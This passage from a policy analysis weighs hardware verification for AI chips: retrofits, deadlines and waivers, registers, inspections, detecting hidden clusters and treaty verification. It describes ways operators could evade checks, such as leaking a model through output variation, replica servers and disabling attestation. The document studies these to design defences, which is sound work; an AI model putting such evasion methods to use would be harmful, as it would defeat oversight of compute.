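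For most fleets, an exemption with registration and an expiry date looks best. After five years the old chips will have lost most of their commercial value, so an operator would give up little by retiring them. If growth has been slow and the old chips still matter, the regulator can require a retrofit instead.

### What a retrofit involves

A retrofit adds verification to chips that an operator already owns. The table's estimate for gateways comes from Cankaya and colleagues. The other estimates come from Scher and Thiergart, who made them in November 2024 with hostile governments in mind, so a domestic rule could accept weaker verification.

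| Retrofit | Who has to help | Estimated readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | The operator | Under 2 years for joint monitoring of a site's perimeter; 1–5 years for tamper-evident chips | Cannot show what a chip computes |
| Firmware update | The chipmaker | 1–3 years for firmware that needs a renewable licence | Physical attacks can defeat it |
| Replacement network card | A hardware company and the operator | Under 2 years to design and test one version; 2–5 years for the full design | Easier to detach than a built-in part |
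| Gateway on the site's external links | A hardware company and the operator | A few months for a demonstration device | Secret work can continue inside |

Large data centers already have cameras. For a retrofit, inspectors would get access to the footage, point some cameras at the racks and seal the servers. A technician who had to break a seal to replace a failed part would log the repair, and an inspector would later check the log against the footage and fit a new seal.

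A firmware update reaches the most chips for the least money, but it needs the chipmaker's help because secure boot prevents operators from loading their own firmware. The update must also block a return to the previous version. Petrie and Aarne warn that even then, an attacker can sometimes load altered firmware by disturbing the chip's voltage. The easiest improvement would be for Nvidia to extend Fleet Intelligence's attestation feature to Hopper chips.

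Replacing a network card takes more work but can reveal more, because the new card can monitor the traffic between chips. Petrie and Aarne also consider replacing the server's management controller. If a site had 40,000 GPUs with one card each, and each replacement took a technician half an hour, fifty technicians would finish in ten weeks, with only a few servers offline at a time. Manufacturing could take longer than installation. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions and thought that mass-producing sensors for them might take up to a couple of years. Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million.

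A gateway avoids this problem because it monitors a site's outside connections, which are far fewer than its chips. Cankaya and colleagues want the device to handle links of 100 gigabits per second. Their software simulation ran at 39 megabits per second, about 2,500 times slower, although other researchers have built specialised hardware that cleans network traffic at the full rate. A harder problem is that an operator could hide data in a model's answers, since the same question can produce slightly different answers on different runs. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers reproducible would prevent most of this leakage. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does so, apparently with little loss of speed.

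Retrofits also have to arrive in time to be useful. For a device that verifies only a chip's location, Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and another year for production and fitting. If work began on the start date, the device would be in place two to three years later. By then, old chips would hold 16 to 6 percent of capacity if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, or 44 to 30 percent if it grew 1.5-fold. A retrofit programme is therefore mainly insurance against slow growth or a late start, and someone has to fund its development before anyone knows whether it will be needed. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that all such research "cannot be purely reactive" because hardware takes so long to change.

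The rule should accept retrofits only for chips that operators installed before the start date. If operators could also retrofit new chips, Nvidia could leave the work to other companies.

### A deadline with nothing to buy

If no chipmaker sells a compliant accelerator by the start date, covered operators will have to stop installing chips or ask for a waiver. The industry grows 2.5-fold a year, so an operator that stopped for six months would have 63 percent of the capacity it would otherwise have had, and one that stopped for a year would have 40 percent. Every leading company would object to such a pause, and few governments would insist on it while foreign rivals kept building.

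The government would probably grant waivers, and chipmakers that expect waivers have less reason to comply. Waivers also enlarge the stock of unverified chips. A one-year general waiver would leave that stock 2.5 times as large as on the original start date, assuming it grows by that factor each year.

The Defense Department's 2007 rule on security chips required only what was available, as does the version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes. Such a clause makes a standoff almost impossible, but it also removes any pressure to develop something new.

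A better approach is to publish the terms of any waiver in advance. For example, a waiver could last six months and cover a fixed number of chips, which the operator would have to register and later retrofit or retire. Operators could keep building, but the future expense of each waived chip would give them a reason to press their suppliers for a compliant one.

### Starting with features that already ship

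The regulator can ensure that compliant products are available when the rule takes effect by first requiring what companies already sell. Companies can introduce software requirements quickly. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, according to Newsroom America. Less than a year later, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

CNAS proposed a similar progression for exported chips, from firmware updates to tamper evidence and finally to protection strong enough to reduce the need for inspections. It also recommended a public prize for finding flaws in today's chips, which would help a regulator judge how far to trust the early stages. Ansari suggests using the H100's existing performance counters for domestic rules where operators cooperate, and reserving guarantee processors for agreements that need more assurance.

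Existing features give the regulator data and practice, but they don't make anyone redesign a chip, so the rule also needs a later step with its own deadline. The Chip Security Act has two steps, and the amendment text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted in June keeps the one-year deadline for the first. Chipmakers may doubt that a distant second step will take effect. If the chance of repeal is 30 percent each year, a requirement four years away has only a 24 percent chance of surviving. A regulator can make the second step more believable by publishing the technical standard at the start, so that chipmakers know what to design even if they doubt the date.

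### A deadline that waits for two vendors

Another option is to tie the deadline to when qualifying chips go on sale. The full requirement would take effect, say, 12 months after a second chipmaker starts selling a qualifying accelerator, so operators would have at least two companies to buy from. Nvidia could not delay the deadline on its own, and a smaller rival could bring it closer by qualifying early.

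But chipmakers that all dislike the rule could postpone it forever by never qualifying. They wouldn't need to conspire, because each could see that the requirement begins only if enough of them qualify. The rule therefore needs a final date that applies even if too few ever do. This brings back some risk that no qualifying chips will be for sale when the requirement begins, but the final date can be several years later than a regulator would otherwise risk choosing.

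The trigger should also require the qualifying chipmakers to have enough output for perhaps half of covered purchases. In the earlier illustration, covered operators bought $240 billion worth of accelerators a year, and a rival had $20 billion in sales. Two rivals of that size could qualify and still be able to supply only a sixth of those purchases. Chips that Google makes for its own use should not count, since nobody else can buy them.

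A rising quota would handle limited supply more smoothly. Covered operators might have to buy 10 percent of their new capacity as verified hardware in the first year, 40 percent in the second and all of it in the fourth. Ten percent of $240 billion is $24 billion, close to what a single smaller chipmaker could supply. That company would gain guaranteed customers early on, while Nvidia would lose a little at first and much more each year it waited. Because no one sells the required feature yet, the quota seems better than a single deadline, provided that operators cannot meet it by putting all their verified chips in buildings used for unimportant work.

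### The rush to buy before the start date

If old chips are exempt, operators have a reason to buy early, and how early depends on how much the feature adds to the price. An operator without a building ready would have to store the chips while they lost value. If chips lose their value evenly over five years, buying early to avoid a 1 percent price increase makes sense only in the last 18 days before the deadline, while avoiding a 10 percent increase justifies buying up to about six months ahead. An operator that can use the chips at once loses nothing by buying early, and one that fears the feature could expose its secrets might stock up even if the feature is cheap.

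If operators bought six months' worth of chips early and capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, old chips would make up 63 percent of capacity one year after the start date, instead of 40 percent. After three years the gap would shrink to 10 percent instead of 6. A chip shortage also limits early buying, because chipmakers cannot quickly produce more. The largest operators could still outbid smaller ones, which would leave more of the exempt chips with the companies the rule targets.

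The exemption should depend on when a chip enters service, not on when the operator orders it. Otherwise a company could sign a contract just before the deadline and receive exempt chips for years. Such commitments can be long, as with OpenAI's 20-year lease on the planned Ohio campus.

The regulator could also limit the full exemption to chips installed before it announces the rule. Chips installed between the announcement and the start date would stay legal, but operators would have to register them immediately and retrofit them once a suitable device became available. Operators would object, correctly, that they could not buy compliant chips in the meantime. A modest requirement, such as a gateway on the site's external links, would address most of that objection and still remove much of the incentive to stockpile.

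## Checking compliance at home and across borders

An operator can satisfy a purchasing rule on paper with an invoice for compliant chips, but the invoice doesn't show where the chips are now, whether their verification features are switched on, or what other chips the operator owns. To find out, the regulator needs a register, a service that receives attestations, inspectors, and a way to look for undeclared clusters.

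### The register and the keys

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose registering chips, data centers, chip factories and even chipmaking equipment under an international scheme. For a national purchasing rule, registering the chips and data centers is enough. Each entry should give the chip's device number, model, owner, site and rack, and the regulator can compare the total number of registered chips with the chipmaker's sales records. Existing American records can't replace this register. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that export filings add up shipments over time and don't show what is at a site today.

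The regulator should not hold any of the secret keys, since it can check signatures with public keys alone. Each chip keeps its own secret key, and the chipmaker keeps the ones that sign firmware and certificates. If the regulator had copies of the secret keys, it could forge a report from any chip, and so could anyone who stole those copies.

Reference values are a harder problem because Nvidia calculates them from its own firmware. If that firmware misreported something, the fingerprints would still match. One remedy is to require chipmakers to give their source code to an independent laboratory, which would compile it and check that the result matches the published fingerprint. The regulator would then sign its own list of approved versions and keep every old list for auditors.

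Someone also has to decide when a certificate is no longer valid. That decision could make a whole fleet non-compliant overnight, so the law should require notice and a stated reason unless a key has leaked.

### A year at one data center

Suppose a company opens a site in January with 40,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to 100,000 H100s and worth about $2 billion. Each GPU signs its first report when technicians switch it on, and the regulator adds the GPU to the register. Each GPU then reports once a day. That makes 14.6 million reports a year, so software has to handle nearly all of them.

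Some chips will break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where technicians physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, this site would replace about 180 a year, or one every two days. The company has to send each failed chip to an approved facility for destruction, because otherwise it could declare working chips broken and use them elsewhere.

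For example, if Nvidia fixes a security flaw in March, the regulator might give operators 30 days to install the new firmware. Operators update a few racks at a time. After the 30 days, the old firmware's fingerprint no longer passes the check, so any chip they missed is detected the next morning.

In June inspectors arrive without warning. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act because its "periodic" audits needn't be random, and an operator that knows the date can move hardware before the auditors come. The inspectors choose 300 device numbers at random. If 1 percent of the registered chips were missing, a sample of that size would include at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

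Inspectors can't rely on labels alone. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the scheme involved putting manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to fool inspectors. The inspectors at our site should therefore disconnect each sampled server from the outside network and have its chips sign a fresh number. A replica can't produce the signature, and disconnecting the server prevents it from forwarding the number to a genuine chip elsewhere.

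Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a cheaper check between visits, in which the regulator names a few chips and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send them in. In rack systems several chips can share a board, so the owner might have to send more chips than the regulator named.

If the rule covers training runs, the operator accounts for its chip use in December, a process Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a log of what its chips did, and a verifier confirms parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the work. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run.

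This is hard at a large site. The 40,000 GPUs provide 350 million chip-hours a year. If 1 percent of those hours are unexplained and the chips work at 40 percent of their peak speed, the missing hours are enough for about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A log that accounts for 99 percent of chip-hours could therefore be used to check compliance with a limit of 10^26 operations, but not with one of 10^25.

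### Features that stay switched off

All of this assumes that the chips send attestation reports. The Defense Department bought security chips for its computers for 17 years without making much use of their attestation, and a covered operator could deliberately do the same. It could buy verified hardware but leave out the reporting software, block that software's network traffic, or run the GPUs in a mode that doesn't support attestation.

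The simplest fix is to define a chip as verified only if it has recently submitted a valid report. If a chip submitted no valid report for two days, the operator would have to explain why. After 30 days the chip would count as unverified, with the same legal consequences as buying an unverified chip. A target such as "99 percent of chips reporting" would be weaker, because the remaining 1 percent of a fleet this size could carry out the run described above.

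Petrie and colleagues would build the deadline into the hardware. Their guarantee processor could stop the accelerator from working unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. An operator can't ignore that as it might a fine. But whoever issues the updates could shut down a data center by withholding one. A legal deadline is probably enough for a domestic company, because a court can punish its executives.

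### Finding clusters nobody registered

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald say this is partly why it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency later began to judge each country on a broader range of information. A chip regulator would repeat the IAEA's earlier mistake if it studied only its daily reports.

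Electricity use is a useful but crude check. The site above draws about 83 megawatts before cooling. Running 2,000 hidden GPUs would add 4 megawatts, or 5 percent, which the operator could attribute to its registered chips being busier than usual.

Power use and cooling are better for finding entire sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts is roughly 10,000 H100s, and a cluster that large needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can fully rule out a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

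Scher and Thiergart are writing about international agreements, where one country may be searching another. A domestic regulator can demand sales records and electricity bills, question the people who install servers, and protect and reward employees who report hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. That seems especially likely here, since a company can't run thousands of GPUs without a fair number of staff knowing.

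The agency also needs staff. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the export-control bureau, BIS, for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt this would close the gap in its resources. They suggest accrediting private auditors, a system that does not yet exist. Enforcing a purchasing rule on perhaps ten domestic companies would take much less work than tracking exports through resellers around the world. If the operators pay the auditors, the regulator should choose which auditor goes where.

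### What the regime puts at risk

Attestation of a chip's identity and firmware reveals little about a company's work, but a daily record of how many chips the company has, and where, is still commercially sensitive. Workload reports could reveal much more, such as the timing and size of a secret training run. The regulator should therefore ask for the least detailed claim that answers its question. For example, in the design by Petrie and colleagues, many chips combine their records into a statement that a model took less than a set amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount.

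The reports should also go directly to the regulator, not through Nvidia's own service. Nvidia invests in some of its customers' projects and reportedly asks other customers for lists of their own customers, so the law shouldn't incidentally give it a daily view of everyone's fleet.

A spy or saboteur could use the register to find the country's most valuable computers and see which ones run outdated firmware. The agency can store addresses and firmware records separately, and its verifier should be able to receive reports but not send commands to chips. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an attacker who takes over the reference servers used for location checks can falsify the timing, so no result should depend on a single server.

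Governments can also misuse control over computing. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that bind every user equally from a power to restrict or even shut down particular users' devices. A purchasing rule needs neither kind of control. Petrie and colleagues argue that verification alone gives a state no new coercive power, but this slightly understates the risk. An official who can see how much computing each company has, and can refuse to renew its licence, has considerable leverage over that company. The law should list the only permitted grounds for refusal and let the company appeal to a court.

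Finally, the regime could entrench the leading chipmakers. Certifying a chip costs about the same whether the maker sells ten thousand or ten million, so the cost per chip is highest for newcomers. A public test laboratory, a common report format and free designs such as Caliptra would all reduce that cost. The regulator could also give new chipmakers extra time until their sales reach a certain size. Operators could then buy some unverified chips, but not many, because small chipmakers have few to sell.

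### Building somewhere else

No verified-hardware rule is known to exist, so nobody has measured how one affects where data centers are built. Research on environmental regulation mostly finds that it moves some investment, but less than labor and energy costs do. Data centers may be more mobile than factories because they deliver their product over cables.

The extra cost of verification alone probably wouldn't send many companies abroad. Verification that met Petrie and Aarne's target would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a GPU. A difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour in the price of electricity matters about as much. A Blackwell GPU with its share of the server uses about 2.1 kilowatts, so over five years that difference adds up to about $910, or 1.8 percent of a $50,000 GPU. Electricity prices can easily differ by more than a cent between two possible sites.

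A prohibition gives companies a much stronger reason to move their computing abroad. When Chinese companies could not import advanced American chips, some rented them in other countries. If the deadline arrived before compliant chips were on sale, covered operators would have a similar reason to build wherever the rule didn't apply.

An American rule could reach most of those places. It could count everything a company owns worldwide and put conditions on exported chips, since under export controls "the law follows the goods" (official guidance, quoted by Avellar and Grunewald). A country that neither designs chips nor hosts the big cloud companies' headquarters has no such reach, and a similar rule there could drive away the few large data centers it has.

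Checking a foreign site is harder than regulating it, because inspectors may need the host government's permission and BIS can't send people everywhere. Avellar and Grunewald suggest live video tours in which the inspector tells local staff which rack to open. Because software can now fake live video, the inspector should also make unexpected requests, such as asking someone to hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald still rate video as less effective than a visit.

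### Why a rival state would not accept the proof

An American regulator can rely on Nvidia's certificates partly because Nvidia has to obey American law, but that same obligation gives China a reason to distrust them. The US government might order Nvidia to certify a key held on an ordinary computer. That computer could then sign any report, and a Chinese verifier would see a valid signature. The US government would have the same doubt about a report from a Huawei chip.

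Publishing the design makes hidden weaknesses easier to find but doesn't rule them out. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published American encryption standards. They think experts from both sides could review software and the logic of a guarantee processor reasonably well once these are designed. Protection against physical tampering is a less mature science, so they lean towards having both sides develop a new design for it together, with a justification for each choice.

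Countries that can't cooperate that closely could each supply a processor for the device. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one would therefore be useless without a matching one in the other. The processors would still need an enclosure that everyone trusts, or two enclosures, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 percent.

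In a cheaper variant, each side builds the protective enclosure for the other's chips, so both have a reason to make it strong. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't extend this to the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in it could let one country restrict the other's computing.

A sound design only helps if the factory builds it. One proposal would place people from each bloc at the factory, send finished chips to randomly chosen test laboratories, and take apart about one device in a thousand. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, that sample would include at least one of them 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). With 100 altered devices, the chance is under 10 percent. Sampling can therefore deter the mass tampering that a secret training run would need, but it could easily miss the single altered device that might be enough to steal a model.

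*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) likewise finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It proposes several layers, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips, all carried out by neutral organisations. The main factories are in Taiwan, which makes any Chinese role in overseeing them extremely sensitive.

Physical access can make up for some of this distrust. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that inspectors inside a data center can often substitute for technical features that don't exist yet. A foreign inspector can count the machines and install cameras without trusting anything Nvidia has signed.

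### From a national rule to an agreement

Petrie and colleagues describe how a domestic security feature might become a tool for treaties. Early versions would be makeshift, perhaps a custom network card that monitors a whole server and is protected by locks, seals and cameras. Governments would then require the technology for certain uses, such as data centers abroad that hold export-controlled models, and might install it in their own high-security sites.

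The international stage would begin only when major governments decide they need assurances from one another, possibly after a serious AI incident. They would extend the existing system to the leading developers' data centers and then to others. Experts from each side would review the design documents and dismantle sample chips to check whether they match. Meanwhile, an international body would register powerful chips, monitor factories, and work on a replacement for the system that everyone had approved.

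Petrie and colleagues admit that the first international version would not be fully trustworthy, because no outsider would have watched the chips being made. They hope that earlier testing would have built enough confidence to rely on it for a while. This is the least convincing step, because tests by American companies and agencies would reassure Americans, but the Chinese government would see a system that grew out of US export controls as part of those controls. A national rule could make foreign confidence more likely by requiring published designs from the start, which costs little more and gives foreign experts years to examine them.

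Whether countries would then keep an agreement depends on what they could gain by cheating. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find an agreement stable if a country that cheats would have at most a 75 percent chance of winning the AI race, if racing carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and if winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the status quo. If losing is worth nothing, cheating at those limits is worth roughly 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, the same as complying. The 75 percent figure assumes that cheating is detected quickly, so the result depends on how well hidden clusters can be found.

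### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. Runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

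The draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. One server with eight B200s has the capacity of 20 H100s, so it would exceed the limit by itself.

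Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities that other parties can monitor, and submit a register. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before transferring any AI chips. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility.

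The limit follows from the ban on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. They concede that clusters this small would be difficult to find, and they describe all their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

Verified hardware has a secondary role in the draft. Scher and colleagues don't believe remote checks on today's chips would be reliable unless the chips' locations are known, because owners could, for instance, decline to update the firmware. They would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access and reduce it as on-chip mechanisms improve. Their list of possible mechanisms includes remote deactivation, the kind of control that a domestic purchasing rule should avoid.

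### What national rules could contribute

The United States and China are far from such a treaty. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails earlier in 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). After their September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

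Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Attestation would do little to verify such a promise, because a chip can prove which program it ran but not whether an officer thought about the answer before acting on it. None of the announced steps limits training runs or clusters, though chips might one day help to verify limits of that kind.

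If the two countries did agree on such limits, a national buyer requirement would have helped the United States prepare for them. It would already have experienced inspectors and a register of its largest fleets. It would also know how often chips fail to report when no one has tampered with them. Without that knowledge, a foreign inspector might mistake every broken GPU for a violation.

But the rule would leave large gaps. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 6,250 times the draft treaty's, and even a duty to register from 10,000 would miss most of the small clusters the treaty covers. China would need a similar rule for its own operators, many of whom are switching to domestic chips that American verifiers have no reason to trust. The treaty's 120 days are also far too short to design new hardware, so inspectors would have to do most of the early checking, regardless of which chips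 operators had bought.

The two governments could start by running agreed tests on finished models, without verifying all of the training. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could do this with only a few trustworthy devices. It would take far fewer chips than equipping every data center, and it would give each side practice judging the other's evidence before anything important depended on it.
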